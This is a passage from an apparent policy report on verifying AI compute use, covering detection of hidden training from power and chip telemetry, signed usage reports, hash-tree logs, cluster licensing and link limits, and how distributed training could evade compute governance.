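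In simulations, the detector identified at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data when the owner made no attempt to hide them. It gave a false alarm in 1% of periods without a large training run, which would mean about three a day at a constantly monitored site. The researchers then tried eight ways of disguising training. The most effective hid up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but over a full day the detector caught at least 87% of those runs, with false alarms in 0.1% of cases.

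In small training experiments, the disguise also increased the computing needed to reach the same result by 93–267%. An owner with a fixed allowance would therefore get much less training out of each license.

These results are promising but come entirely from simulated power data. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that other equipment with a similar rhythm could also set off the detector. Measurements closer to the chip have better experimental support. Kimpson and colleagues cite a study by Gargiulo and Kulp in which a fast current probe on a GPU's power cables distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. Installing such a probe on every chip would be much more work than metering a building.

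#### Readings from the chip

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. The researchers collected them once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. The runs included training, using finished models, and unrelated work such as rendering and cryptocurrency mining. In 421 of them, the researchers tried to disguise training as something else.

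One classifier identified training with 98.2% accuracy. It wrongly flagged about 3% of other work as training, so a site with 10,000 chips doing no training could have around 300 false alarms at any moment. An inspector would probably want to see the same result for some time before acting on it.

The classifier was worse at recognizing disguised training if it hadn't seen that type of disguise before. It did worst against attackers who had studied an earlier version of it, detecting 43–87% of their runs. Training spread over several chips was much easier to detect, at 99.6% or better, which is encouraging because training a large model takes thousands of chips.

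These checks depend on genuine readings. Rahman and Tajdari say a data-center owner must not be able to change the readings, replace them on the way to the inspector, or alter the monitoring software. A license meter needs much the same protections, so an attack that defeats the meter might also defeat the classifier.

#### Timing and memory tests

Monfared and colleagues time how long a chip takes to solve a set problem, so their tests don't rely on the chip's sensors. A busy chip takes longer because the problem competes with its other work.

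Besides matrix multiplication, the team tested two other tasks on a T4, an older and smaller Nvidia chip: puzzles that the chip solves by guessing many answers in parallel, and calculations in which every step depends on the previous one. Both took longer when a language model was running at the same time, and larger models generally caused longer delays. Guessing times vary widely by chance, so an inspector would need many solutions (the team collected 1,000 in one test). The step-by-step calculations had much more predictable times.

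The clearest result came from a memory test on an H100. The chip had to store 60 gigabytes of random data and answer queries that required reading it. Over 550 measurements, the chip took at least 350 milliseconds longer if the data was in the host computer's memory instead of its own. Running a very large language model pushed some of the data out of the chip's memory, and the delay revealed this. However, an H100 normally has only 80 gigabytes of memory, so the test would take up most of it even when the owner is honest.

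The team didn't calculate how often any of these tests would give a wrong answer. Without those error rates, an authorizer could use a slow response as a reason to investigate but not to revoke a license. The tests also don't count operations, since a delay shows only that the chip was busy at that moment.

### Which false counts electricity can expose

Electricity measurements are most useful when the count is completely wrong. If a license meter shows no work all day while an A100 draws 300 watts, something is clearly wrong, because the chip's background power was below 100 watts in every measurement. Smaller amounts of hidden work could go unnoticed even when the meter shows none. The uncertainty in background power alone could hide work equal to about 26% of the chip's capacity at the lowest energy per operation, or about 5% at the energy per operation of a real language-model layer.

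Checking the counts against electricity use can also expose a report of work that never happened, which an owner might submit to stockpile licenses. An A100 idling at 63 watts uses 5.4 million joules in a day. A full day of fp16 work at peak speed would need at least 30 million, so the owner of an idle chip couldn't plausibly claim to have done that work.

| False count | Can electricity expose it? |
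|---|---|
| No work recorded while the chip runs at high power | Yes |
| Heavy use reported for an idle chip | Yes |
| A cycle counter that stops while the chip keeps working | Usually, if the meter records power over time |
| A cycle counter that runs slowly | Not reliably, because power doesn't reveal clock speed |
| An operation counter that misses part of the work | Often not, even if it misses more than half |
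| Operations recorded in the wrong number format | Not reliably, because energy per operation varies so much |

An authorizer should treat a large discrepancy between electricity use and the count as grounds for inspecting the chip or rerunning some of the declared work. It shouldn't use electricity to correct the count, such as by adding 20% to an owner's total when power use looks high, because the owner may have run a program that uses more energy per operation.

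The external meter also measures power drawn by unregistered equipment. If a building draws far more power than its registered chips and cooling could use, inspectors have a reason to look for other chips, though they would first need reliable totals for the ones they know about.

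## Combining reports from many chips into one record

To compare a building's electricity use with its license meters, an inspector needs one total for all the chips inside. As a first step, each chip signs a usage report stating how much work it did in a period. Nvidia's existing attestation checks don't cover the amount of work done, so these reports would need at least new firmware.

Electric-car charging is a useful precedent. According to Open Charge Alliance's *Signed meter values in OCPP*, charging stations need to send signed readings to comply with German calibration law, and customers can use these readings to check what they are paying for. Mull and Müller's *Open Charge Metering Format* specifies a record with the meter's serial number, its readings, and a counter that rises by exactly one with each record. A series of records fails verification if one is missing, if someone has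 added one, or if the serial number changes. Chip records need much the same protection, although a chip's owner would profit from readings that are too low rather than too high, as a charging company would.

### What a usage report contains

A report from an AI chip would also have to list licenses. The table shows what chip 4471 might send after its fourth month in use, if each license allows 10^15 cycles.

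| Field | Example | Problem it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Chip ID | 4471 | A report from a chip that isn't in the registry |
| Sequence number | 4 | A missing or duplicate report |
| Period, with a nonce from the auditor | Days 91 to 120 | An old report presented as a new one |
| Count at the start and end | 11.7 × 10^15 and 15.9 × 10^15 cycles | Work left out between two periods |
| Licenses loaded | Numbers 13 to 17 | A license the authorizer never issued |
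| Allowance left | 0.7 × 10^15 cycles | Licensed work that has gone missing |
| Restarts | 1 | A claimed power cut that never happened |
| Signature | Made with the chip's device key | Any change to the report after signing |

The chip ran for 4.2 × 10^15 cycles, or about 24 days at two billion cycles a second. Its counts are running totals, like the reading on a household electricity meter, so the auditor can work out a missing month's work from the reports before and after it. If report 5 never arrives but report 6 does, the auditor can subtract the end count in report 4 from the start count in report 6.

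Petrie and Aarne list accurate timekeeping among the requirements for flexHEG, but the auditor can date a report without relying on the chip's clock. The chip must have signed the report after the auditor sent the nonce and before the report arrived.

As with any attestation, a wrong count from a faulty meter would still pass all these checks.

### From the chip to the auditor

At the end of each period, each chip would send its report to a collector, a server that gathers reports from one site and forwards them to the auditor. The owner could run the collector, since any change to a report would invalidate its signature, but the owner could still withhold reports.

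In one version of Shavit's proposal for fingerprinting model weights, the chip signs each fingerprint, sends it to a server the inspector trusts, and stops working until the server acknowledges it. Doing the same for usage reports would make them hard to withhold. However, a network fault could then stop a chip, and the other chips in a training run would have to wait for it. Allowing a few days for late reports would avoid most of these interruptions.

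For isolated sites, Shavit suggests storing the fingerprints in the chip's permanent memory until an inspection. Usage reports could also leave the site on a disk. At 500 bytes each, reports from 100,000 chips would take up only 50 megabytes.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that a chip could receive new licenses only after auditors have evidence of how its owner has been using it. A chip that stopped reporting could then work only until its stored licenses ran out. This is probably the most practical way to enforce reporting, but it depends on issuing licenses in small batches, because a chip with a year's supply could run for a year without reporting.

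### Reconciling the reports with the licenses

Once the reports arrive, the auditor can check them against the licenses in the same way that a bookkeeper checks spending against a bank balance:

opening allowance + licenses issued = work reported + allowance remaining + allowance lost at resets

The remaining allowance includes any licenses the chip hasn't loaded yet. Suppose chip 4471 started the month with 0.3 × 10^15 cycles left and the authorizer issued it licenses 13 to 18.

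| Item | Cycles (× 10^15) |
|---|---|
| Opening allowance | 0.3 |
| Licenses 13 to 18 | 6.0 |
| **Total to account for** | **6.3** |
| Work reported | 4.2 |
| Left on license 17 | 0.7 |
| License 18, not yet loaded | 1.0 |
| Lost in a power cut | 0.4 |
| **Total accounted for** | **6.3** |

If the right-hand side of the equation is larger than the left, the chip might have accepted forged licenses or kept running after its allowance reached zero. If it is smaller, some work or some licenses are missing from the record.

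The least reliable item is the allowance lost in the power cut. If the chip saves its work count only occasionally, a power cut could erase the latest part of the count along with the allowance, and real work would then look like lost allowance. A cautious auditor would treat all 0.4 × 10^15 lost cycles as possible work, which puts the chip's maximum for the month at 4.6 × 10^15.

Reconciliation also can't detect a meter that undercounts. The chip adds the same cycles to its count that it subtracts from its allowance, so the count would still match the allowance used.

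### Chips that don't report

The auditor also has to compare the reports with the chip registry. Every registered chip should either report or have an explanation for not reporting, such as being idle, broken or removed. Being idle explains a missing report only if the chip has no power, because an idle chip that is switched on can still report.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that inspectors could confirm a whole data center's shutdown from its power draw if they know about any on-site generators. They could check individual chips by serial number. A removed chip would need either a registry entry showing its new location or proof that it was destroyed.

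Suppose a site has 1,000 registered chips, and 12 of them send no reports for 30 days. Each chip can run at two billion cycles a second and do 10^15 16-bit operations a second, or twice as many 8-bit ones. The most work that could be missing from the record depends on whether those 12 chips still enforce their licenses.

| Assumption about the 12 silent chips | Missing cycles | Missing 16-bit operations | Missing 8-bit operations |
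|---|---|---|---|
| Someone disabled the license check, and they ran all month | 6.2 × 10^16 | 3.1 × 10^22 | 6.2 × 10^22 |
| They obey their licenses, and each had 10^15 cycles left | 1.2 × 10^16 | 6.0 × 10^21 | 1.2 × 10^22 |

Even the largest figure is only 0.6% of the EU's 10^25 threshold. If inspectors could account for nine of the silent chips, that figure would fall by three quarters. Small errors in the other 988 meters matter almost as much, because if they all read 1% low, they could miss as much work as ten silent chips could do.

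The gap matters more the longer it lasts and the more chips it involves. In a year, 12 chips could do 3.8 × 10^23 16-bit operations, more than GPT-3's training required. If 1.2% of a fleet of 100,000 chips did not report, those 1,200 chips could reach 10^25 operations in about 96 days.

Shavit warns that several owners could each contribute a few chips to a forbidden training run, and suggests that an international inspector treat all owners as one. An auditor should therefore add up the chips that have not reported across all sites before dismissing the number at any one site.

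Most chips that fail to report will probably have innocent reasons. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting with a request for clarification when evidence is ambiguous. If that doesn't settle the matter, inspectors could temporarily check more chips at the site. These investigations would inconvenience the owner, who therefore has a good reason to keep careful records.

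### Detecting deleted or altered entries

The chips sign their own reports, but the owner writes the entries that explain why a chip has not reported. Before an inspection, the owner might backdate a breakdown or delete an awkward entry. An append-only log makes such changes detectable because new entries go at the end, and changing or removing an old one leaves evidence.

These logs usually rely on a hash tree. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and nobody can practically find two different pieces of data with the same hash. For four entries, A to D, the collector hashes each one, combines the hashes in pairs, and continues until it has a single value called the root:

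root = H(H(H(A), H(B)), H(H(C), H(D)))

If anyone changes or deletes an entry, the root changes too. The owner sends the root to the auditor every day, so the owner can't rewrite the log afterward without the auditor being able to detect it.

To prove that B is in the log, the owner reveals B, the hash of A and the combined hash of C and D. The auditor recalculates the root and compares it with the one on file. This proof takes ten hashes for a log of 1,000 entries and 20 for a log of a million. The owner can also use about a dozen hashes to prove that a log of 2,000 entries still begins with the same 1,000 as before. Public logs of website security certificates already work this way.

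A hash tree can't reveal that a report never entered the log, so the auditor still needs the registry and the sequence numbers. The owner could also keep two versions of the log and show them to different auditors. To catch this, the auditors have to compare the roots they receive.

### Publishing totals without each chip's details

A full record could expose secrets such as the size of a training run or how often a company's hardware fails. The simplest solution is for an auditor to see everything and publish only the total. Baker and colleagues point to nuclear inspections, in which inspectors read the logs of monitoring devices on site while the facility's owner supervises. This approach requires an auditor that everyone trusts.

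The flexHEG design puts that trust in hardware. Petrie and colleagues propose that guarantee processors exchange authenticated messages and combine their results to support a claim about a whole group of chips.

Another option is to put the counts into the hash tree. Each node would contain the sum of the two counts below it as well as their combined hash. If four chips report 4.2, 3.9, 4.6 and 0 (in units of 10^15 cycles), the next level contains 8.1 and 4.6, and the root contains 12.7. The owner publishes only the root's hash and total.

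The auditor then picks chips at random, and the owner has to reveal their reports and the sums between them and the root. Since the owner has already published the root, it can't adjust the reports to suit the auditor's choice. The auditor would have to reject negative counts because they could cancel out real work. Each entry needs a random secret number, because an outsider could otherwise guess a chip's count by hashing likely values until one matched.

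Random checks could miss a few false entries and would reveal some neighboring chips' counts. They also aren't a good way to find chips that didn't report, so the auditor would still want a list of every chip ID in the log.

### Compute accounting

Even a perfect count of the work doesn't show what the work was for. Scher and Thiergart propose an approach called compute accounting, in which data-center operators also keep a registry of what their chips were doing. Inspectors would verify enough entries that the operator could argue too little unverified chip time remains for a violation.

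One way to verify an entry is to rerun small parts of a declared training run in a data center that both sides trust. The registry would then need to hold the training data, the settings and saved copies of the model, which would make it far more sensitive than a set of usage reports.

The share of chip time an operator has to verify depends on the size of the forbidden run and how long it could last. For an operator with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, a run of 10^25 operations needs at least 2.8 million chip-hours, and one of 10^26 needs 28 million.

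| Forbidden run | Share to verify if the run must finish in 30 days | Share to verify if it could take a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | 96.1% | 99.7% |
| 10^26 operations | 61.4% | 96.8% |

Compute accounting is therefore much more promising for stopping runs that would use a large part of an operator's capacity. Ordinary gaps in the registry could hide a violation by a smaller run.

Electrical measurements could help check an operator's claim that its chips are idle or running finished models. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the current supplied to a GPU and flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows containing forbidden training, including disguised training. The method raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but at that rate, monitoring 1,000 chips would produce about 2,700 false alarms a day.

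#### The gap left by repeated operations

Scher and Thiergart acknowledge a weakness in compute accounting. Chips often repeat operations during training, so an operator could overstate the repetition and use the difference to hide other work.

For example, an operator might declare a run that needs 10^25 operations and say that recalculating activations added a third. The license meters should then show about 1.33 × 10^25. If the operator stored the activations instead, it could spend the other 3.3 × 10^24 operations on something else and still match the expected total. Rerunning part of the declared program wouldn't show which method the operator used, because both can produce the same model.

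Baker and colleagues examine several ways to limit this gap. One is to compare chip-hours, assuming that the operator ran its declared work efficiently:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × assumed utilization)

The result depends heavily on the assumed utilization. If the operator actually achieves 50% of peak speed, a run of 10^25 operations takes 5.6 million chip-hours.

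| Utilization the inspector assumes | Chip-hours accounted for | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6.9 million | The operator can hide 1.4 million chip-hours |
| 50% | 5.6 million | The totals match |
| 60% | 4.6 million | An honest operator can't explain 0.9 million chip-hours |

At 50% utilization, 1.4 million hidden chip-hours would allow another 2.5 × 10^24 operations. Baker and colleagues prefer to assume high efficiency, which makes cheating harder but causes more false alarms. They suggest reducing these by helping honest operators run their programs more efficiently, perhaps with some compensation.

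Their second method limits how many operations a chip may execute for each one the model needs:

executed operations accounted for = declared operations × permitted ratio

They would estimate the executed operations from physical measurements, but an accurate on-chip meter could supply the number directly. A permitted ratio of 1 closes the gap, but it also rules out recalculating activations, which Baker and colleagues say would make training substantially less efficient. A ratio of 1 is much more reasonable for running finished models, which normally involves no such recalculation.

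### Cloud billing records

The chip-hours that cloud providers record for billing could also help an auditor. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) used "compute accounting" more narrowly to mean estimating how much computation a customer used. The simplest method closely resembles the European Commission's hardware-based one, with the rental time as the running time. Customers would find it very hard to falsify the rental time because the provider records it.

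But Ansari notes that billing records don't cover chips that companies run on their own premises or add up a customer's use across several providers. A customer could train a model partly with one provider and finish it with another, and neither provider would see the total.

*Governing Through the Cloud* compares splitting a training run among providers to splitting a bank transaction to avoid a reporting rule. It recommends that providers record how fast a customer is computing as well as the total. A customer with enough chips to cross a threshold would then stand out even if it left before crossing it. The paper also argues that few providers have the capacity for such large runs, and that splitting a run far larger than any before it might take more than ten providers. That argument weakens as more companies build large data centers, or if developers learn to train equally capable models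 with less computation.

The provider may also have reasons to help conceal the work. Many AI developers run their own data centers or have close financial ties to a cloud company, so *Governing Through the Cloud* recommends extra outside scrutiny in those cases.

Usage reports would cover any chip in the registry, regardless of who owned the building it was in. But several customers may use the same cloud chip in a month, and its report would give only their combined total. The authorizer would need billing records to divide that total among customers, and further evidence to attribute a customer's share to a particular model.

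Comparing the two records could also reveal errors in either one. One chip-hour at two billion cycles a second is 7.2 × 10^12 cycles, so a provider that billed for 600,000 chip-hours should have reports totaling about 4.3 × 10^18 cycles, or somewhat less if customers left some chips switched off. A much lower total would suggest missing reports or meters that undercount. A much higher total would mean that the chips did work nobody paid for, which could simply be the provider's own.

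## Bounding a training run that is spread over many chips

Usage reports show how much work each chip did, but not which chips worked together. Licenses don't show this either, because each one limits a single chip and a large training run uses thousands. A chip capable of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% utilization, does about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in 100 days, so about 29,000 of these chips could complete a run of 10^26 operations in that time. Each would use 17 or 18 of Petrie's 10^15-cycle licenses, as would any other chip kept equally busy.

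Smaller allowances don't solve this. If the authorizer halved them, the owner could use 58,000 chips or take 200 days. Limiting the owner's total to 10^25 operations would work for a single owner, but it would leave nine tenths of a 29,000-chip data center's capacity unused, even if the owner wanted to run ten unrelated projects. Several owners could also get around the limit by pooling their chips.

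Owners might lie if the authorizer asked what their chips were doing. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer who claims to use 80% of a data center for running finished models and 20% for training, but is using all of it for one training run. With 29,000 chips, the developer would declare 2 × 10^25 training operations and perform 10^26.

### A count that travels with the data

Petrie and Aarne's solution is to attach a record of past work to the data that chips exchange. It relies on the interlock, the guarantee processor on an accelerator's only data path, and assumes that the interlock already has an accurate count of its own accelerator's operations. The method has five steps:

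1. The owner turns every accelerator off for long enough to erase its memory, then turns it back on.
2. Each interlock creates a new session ID for its accelerator and sets that session's count to zero.
3. As the accelerator works, the interlock increases the count.
4. Whenever the accelerator sends data to another one, the interlock sends its entire log first. The log lists every session that could have influenced the data, with a count for each.
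5. The receiving interlock adds any new sessions to its own log. If a session is already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

The sum of the counts in a chip's log is the largest number of operations that could have contributed to the data on that chip.

Sending one running total would count some work twice. In Petrie and Aarne's example, chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back.

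| Event | Single running total | Separate counts |
|---|---|---|
| A does 2,000 operations | A has 2,000 | A's log: A 2,000 |
| B receives the result and does 1,000 more | B has 3,000 | B's log: A 2,000, B 1,000 |
| A receives B's result | A has 2,000 + 3,000 = 5,000 | A's log: A 2,000, B 1,000 |

The single total is 5,000, although the chips did only 3,000 operations. With separate counts, A can identify 2,000 of the operations as its own. Keeping the higher count is correct because a session's count never falls, so the higher one is always more recent.

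The error would grow quickly in real training, where chips exchange results constantly. If two chips added each other's totals at every exchange, both totals would at least double each time. After ten exchanges, they would be about a thousand times too high.

Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor enforce a limit by blocking any operation that would take a run over it, such as merging two earlier results. When a finished model leaves the system, it could carry a signed certificate with the full log, so that a later project using the model wouldn't count the same work twice.

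The log can overstate the size of a run, because it includes all work that could have influenced a result. Suppose two teams each do a project of 6 × 10^25 operations under a limit of 10^26. If a chip in one project sends even a small file to the other, the second project's log then includes the first's and exceeds the limit. Honest developers would have to keep their projects separate and restart chips when moving them between projects.

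#### The size of the log

Each log entry needs 16 bytes for the session ID and 12 for the count, plus one bit to show whether the source is an accelerator or outside data. A log with a million sources would take about 30 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne consider this small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange.

For a run on 29,000 chips, the log would be only about 0.8 megabytes. But some training methods send small messages often, and adding 0.8 megabytes to a one-megabyte message would nearly double the traffic. Petrie and Aarne suggest that devices partway through the network could combine the counts for groups of chips to shorten the log.

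During a long transfer, a chip could send its log, do more work, and include the results in the data still being sent. To prevent this, the interlock could add an allowance for extra work to the count in advance, and stop the transfer if the chip exceeds it. The interlock would also hold back incoming data until the transfer ends. The allowances don't accumulate, because the receiving chip keeps the highest count instead of adding the counts together. One second of work at 10^15 operations a second on each of 29,000 chips would add less than a millionth of a 10^26 run.

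### What the log misses

#### Results disguised as outside data

Every training run needs data from outside the system, such as text, images or questions from users. An owner could hide earlier work by stopping a run just below the limit, saving the model, restarting the chips with new session IDs, and loading the saved model as "data". The new log would then start at zero. Two groups of chips could also train one model in parallel by sending each other results as outside data.

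Petrie and Aarne propose that the interlock record the size and hash of all incoming data. An auditor would inspect the data, perhaps by checking random samples, and sign the hash if people rather than a model had produced the data. The auditor would need access to the developer's training data, which is often a trade secret. Checking where the data came from could also be hard because AI models now write so much of the text online.

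The other option is a delay. The chip would accept data only with proof from an auditor or a public blockchain that the data's hash existed some months earlier. The owner couldn't begin the delay early, because nobody can hash a model before it exists.

With a limit of 10^26 operations and a three-month delay, a developer who wanted to reach 10^27 would need ten runs. Petrie and Aarne say this would take at least 30 months, although ten runs have only nine gaps between them, or 27 months of waiting. For an operator with 290,000 chips, the delay would lengthen a 100-day project to about 30 months. The operator could use the chips for other projects during each wait, so the delay would not waste computing power.

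The delay would also burden honest users. A developer would have to wait three months to train on last week's news, and a chatbot can't work if a user's question takes that long to reach it. Petrie and Aarne would therefore let in small amounts of unexplained data and keep a running total of it.

If that exemption is large enough for a busy chatbot, it could also let in parts of a hidden training run. A billion tokens of text take up about two gigabytes, and with the compression methods described below, an update to a 72-billion-parameter model can take up about one gigabyte. Text can also be a problem, since a developer could train a new model on an existing model's answers without loading any of the existing model's weights.

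Petrie and Aarne think a delay of a few seconds might be enough to stop two groups of chips from training together in parallel. That seems doubtful now, because if the groups exchange results every ten minutes, a five-second delay adds less than 1% to the training time.

#### Unsent results and broken interlocks

The log also misses work whose results a chip never sends. Suppose 100 chips each try to solve a problem to produce training data, and only the ten that succeed send their answers. The work of the other 90 won't appear in the trained model's log, although under the European Commission's guidelines it would normally count.

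A broken interlock could be even more damaging. It could receive data with a log of 10^26 operations and pass it on with an empty log, leaving the receiving chips with no record of the earlier work. To disable license checks, an owner has to defeat them on thousands of chips, but a few broken interlocks in the right places might be enough to falsify the operation count. Comparing the log with the chips' usage reports could reveal that a lot of work was missing from the log, though the owner might explain the difference as failed experiments.

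### Limiting which chips can work together

An authorizer could limit the number of chips that can take part in a run instead of counting the run's operations. The main proposals differ in who sets that limit and how easily it can change.

| | Who sets the limit | Can it change later? | Inspectors on site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster license | The authorizer, for each group of chips | Yes, with a new license | Not if the interlocks are secure |
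| Link limits | The parties to an agreement, through network equipment | Yes, by changing the equipment | Yes |
| Fixed sets | The manufacturer, before sale | No | Not if the chips are hard to alter |

#### Licenses for a cluster

A cluster license would permit a group of named chips to exchange data. In a protocol that Petrie and Aarne describe, the owner declares which chips need to communicate. Each guarantee processor then requests the authorizer's permission to send data to the chips on its list. If the authorizer agrees, it returns a signed approval and those chips' public keys. The guarantee processor encrypts its data so that only the approved chips can read it.

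An approval with a time limit can cap a run without counting operations. At 10^15 operations a second each, 1,157 chips can't do more than 10^25 operations in 100 days. As with cycle-based licenses, that figure assumes full speed, so an honest developer with 40% utilization would reach only 4 × 10^24.

The approval could name a particular training run. Petrie and colleagues describe joint approval of large runs, and approving a named run would be closer to that than licensing chip time is.

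Encryption doesn't stop an owner from saving a model at the end of one license and loading it under the next, so this approach also needs rules for outside data. Each chip uses one key for everything it sends, so an attacker who breaks into one guarantee processor could read or fake messages from every chip that sends data to it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that chips occasionally sign a hash of their past messages with their private keys, which would expose fakes afterward.

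#### Limits on the links between chips

Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data center into pods of about 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and very slow ones between them. A pod could still run a finished model, because questions and answers contain little data. Training across several pods would be much slower, because the pods have to exchange gradients, the adjustments to the model's weights computed in each training step.

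The estimate uses Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, its gradients take up about 810 gigabytes, and each training step took 6.2 seconds. A pod would therefore have to send and receive around 131 gigabytes a second. Running the finished model would require an estimated 85 kilobytes a second per pod, about 1.5 million times less.

Developers can narrow that gap. Scher and Thiergart assume developers could make the gradients 100 times smaller and exchange them 100 times less often, which would bring the requirement down to 13.1 megabytes a second. They suggest a limit of 125 kilobytes (one megabit) a second in each direction, which is enough for text but about 100 times too slow for training.

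An owner might instead put different layers of a model on different pods, which would then exchange the layers' outputs rather than gradients for the whole model. In Scher and Thiergart's example, the limit would allow only 12.5 tokens a second, or 1,250 with strong compression, compared with about 2.6 million a second in Llama's training.

Under the limit, honest users would need about 75 days to load the Llama model into a pod, so Scher and Thiergart suggest a switch that allows fast transfers every 48 hours or so. But at a typical data-center speed of 400 gigabits a second, a pod could send a full set of weights in 16 seconds. Pods that exchanged weights every 48 hours would do almost 28,000 training steps in between, compared with the 500 that researchers have tested on a small model. Training would probably suffer badly, but a fast link that only let data in would be safer, because a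 pod that couldn't send its results couldn't contribute much to a shared run.

Images and video are harder to accommodate. At the suggested limit, a one-megabyte image would take eight seconds to leave a pod, and all 128 chips would share that link. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping many pods for text only and supervising the others more closely.

Inspectors would need regular access and cameras to check the cables and switches. They would also have to look for hidden radios, since a link about as fast as a 5G phone's could be enough for training. Scher and Thiergart suggest metal enclosures that block radio signals. They think the system could be ready in less than two years, mostly with existing technology. A government that left the agreement could easily reconnect its chips.

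#### Chips sold in fixed sets

Fixed sets, an idea from RAND's 2024 paper, build the limit into the product by letting each chip communicate at high speed only with the other chips in its set. A set of 128 chips at 40% utilization would take more than six years to do 10^25 operations.

Burga, in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, proposes using export rules to encourage such features. A company in certain countries could import the equivalent of 200 H100s a year without an export license, or up to 1,700 if the chips had certified security features, such as fixed sets of chips or slow links outside the set. The higher limit is significant because 1,700 freely connected H100s could do 10^25 operations in about 170 days. Burga warns that some of these features may need years of research.

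Petrie and colleagues would let every chip fall back on a minimal set of rules. These rules could work in much the same way, provided they limit a cluster's outside links as well as its size.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) combines fixed sets of chips, offline licensing and caps on operations in one plan for stopping very large runs. The combination makes sense because a license limits how long each set can run, and the fixed set limits how many chips can easily work together.

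### Training over slow links

Both link limits and fixed sets depend on large training runs needing fast connections, and that need is shrinking. In DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then the sites combine their changes and continue from the result. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that such methods often reduce communication by a factor of up to 500, which could make training possible at ordinary internet speeds.

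The largest published example is *Covenant-72B* (2026), a language model with about 72 billion parameters that participants trained together over the internet. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the run used 4.8 × 10^23 operations. That is about a twentieth of 10^25 operations, but more than GPT-3's training run used. The developers compressed the updates by a factor of 146 with very little loss of quality, and the chips spent 94.5% of the time computing rather than waiting for data.

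Other groups have divided a single model among sites instead of giving each site a full copy. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) mentions a public run of this kind with a 7.5-billion-parameter model. It also cites earlier work in which this method needed less communication relative to computation as models grew.

Sites no longer have to keep pace with each other either. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a Google method in which groups of chips train at different speeds and send parts of the model to a central program. The program combines what it receives once a minimum number of groups have sent their parts, without waiting for the rest. The resulting models performed about as well as those from standard training. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year, one tightly connected group spent 40% of its time on useful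 work, compared with 86% for 16 independent groups. Inspectors who shut down one site therefore might not stop a run.

#### What a hidden run would cost

Rahman modeled a developer who avoids registration by keeping each site below the power of 16 H100s. The sites have ordinary 100-megabit internet connections, and the developer has about two years.

| Target (operations) | Sites | Cost of hardware | Operations the chips actually do | Equivalent efficient run in one data center |
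|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 2.7 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.5 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The chips do much more work than the target because distributed training is inefficient. Rahman calculates useful work as

useful operations = operations performed × η

where η combines the losses from infrequent exchanges, from compression, and from copies of the model drifting apart. Drift is usually the largest. At 34 sites, η is about 0.37. The last column is lower still for the larger runs, because each site has limited memory and the developer has to train a smaller model for longer than would be ideal. Rahman considers that adjustment too harsh in mild cases, since developers often prefer smaller models, which are cheaper to run.

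These losses make licensing more effective against distributed runs than Rahman's costs suggest. A license meter counts every operation against the developer's allowance, including the wasted ones. In the largest example, the developer would use about 12 times as much allowance as an equally good run in one data center. Splitting the chips among thousands of buildings wouldn't avoid the metering, because each chip would still need licenses. But the developer could use older chips without meters, and Rahman notes that distributed training can mix different types of hardware.

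The estimates for large runs are uncertain because Rahman extrapolated the main efficiency figures from experiments with models of up to 16 billion parameters and no more than 16 copies. Rahman also assumes that the developer has enough good training data. The result for 10^24 operations is fairly convincing, since training Covenant-72B took almost half that many, but the result for 10^26 is much more speculative.

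#### How slow a link has to be

Rahman also estimated the cheapest hardware for the 10^25 target at different connection speeds.

| Connection at each site | Chips | Cost of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 megabits per second | 256 | $13 million |
| 100 megabits per second | 544 | $31 million |
| 30 megabits per second | 8,400 | $119 million |
| 10 megabits per second | about 49,000 | $2.8 billion |

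The number of chips rises partly because the cheapest type changes. Even so, a limit of 100 megabits a second hardly matters to a well-funded developer, while a limit of 10 is a serious obstacle. Fixed sets would block the communication DiLoCo needs only if they also restrict slow links. Rahman writes that they would block it directly, but a set that blocks fast connections and allows ordinary internet speeds would leave enough capacity for training.

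Scher and Thiergart's limit of one megabit a second still looks strong. Even after 150-fold compression, an update to a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 12 hours to send, as long as roughly 7,000 training steps. The margin is smaller for smaller models and will shrink if compression improves. They expect to have to change the limit over time, which is easy with network equipment but much harder with fixed sets of chips already sold.

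The same limit wouldn't work on the public internet. Rahman points out that a site with hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of chips can easily pay for a good connection, and that slowing everyone's connection to stop such a site would be politically unacceptable. Monitoring traffic isn't promising either, because the training needs less than 40 megabits a second and the owner can encrypt and disguise the traffic. Link limits are therefore useful only for chips that inspectors already know about.

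Memory matters as well as computing power. Fifty A100s have about the same computing power as 16 H100s but more than three times the memory, so each site can hold a larger model. Rahman recommends that registration rules also apply to any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. This rule would raise the cost of a hidden 10^25 model by about 50% and require around five times as many sites to reach the same quality. A limit on the size of a fixed set of chips should probably include memory for the same reason.

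### Splitting the model instead of the run

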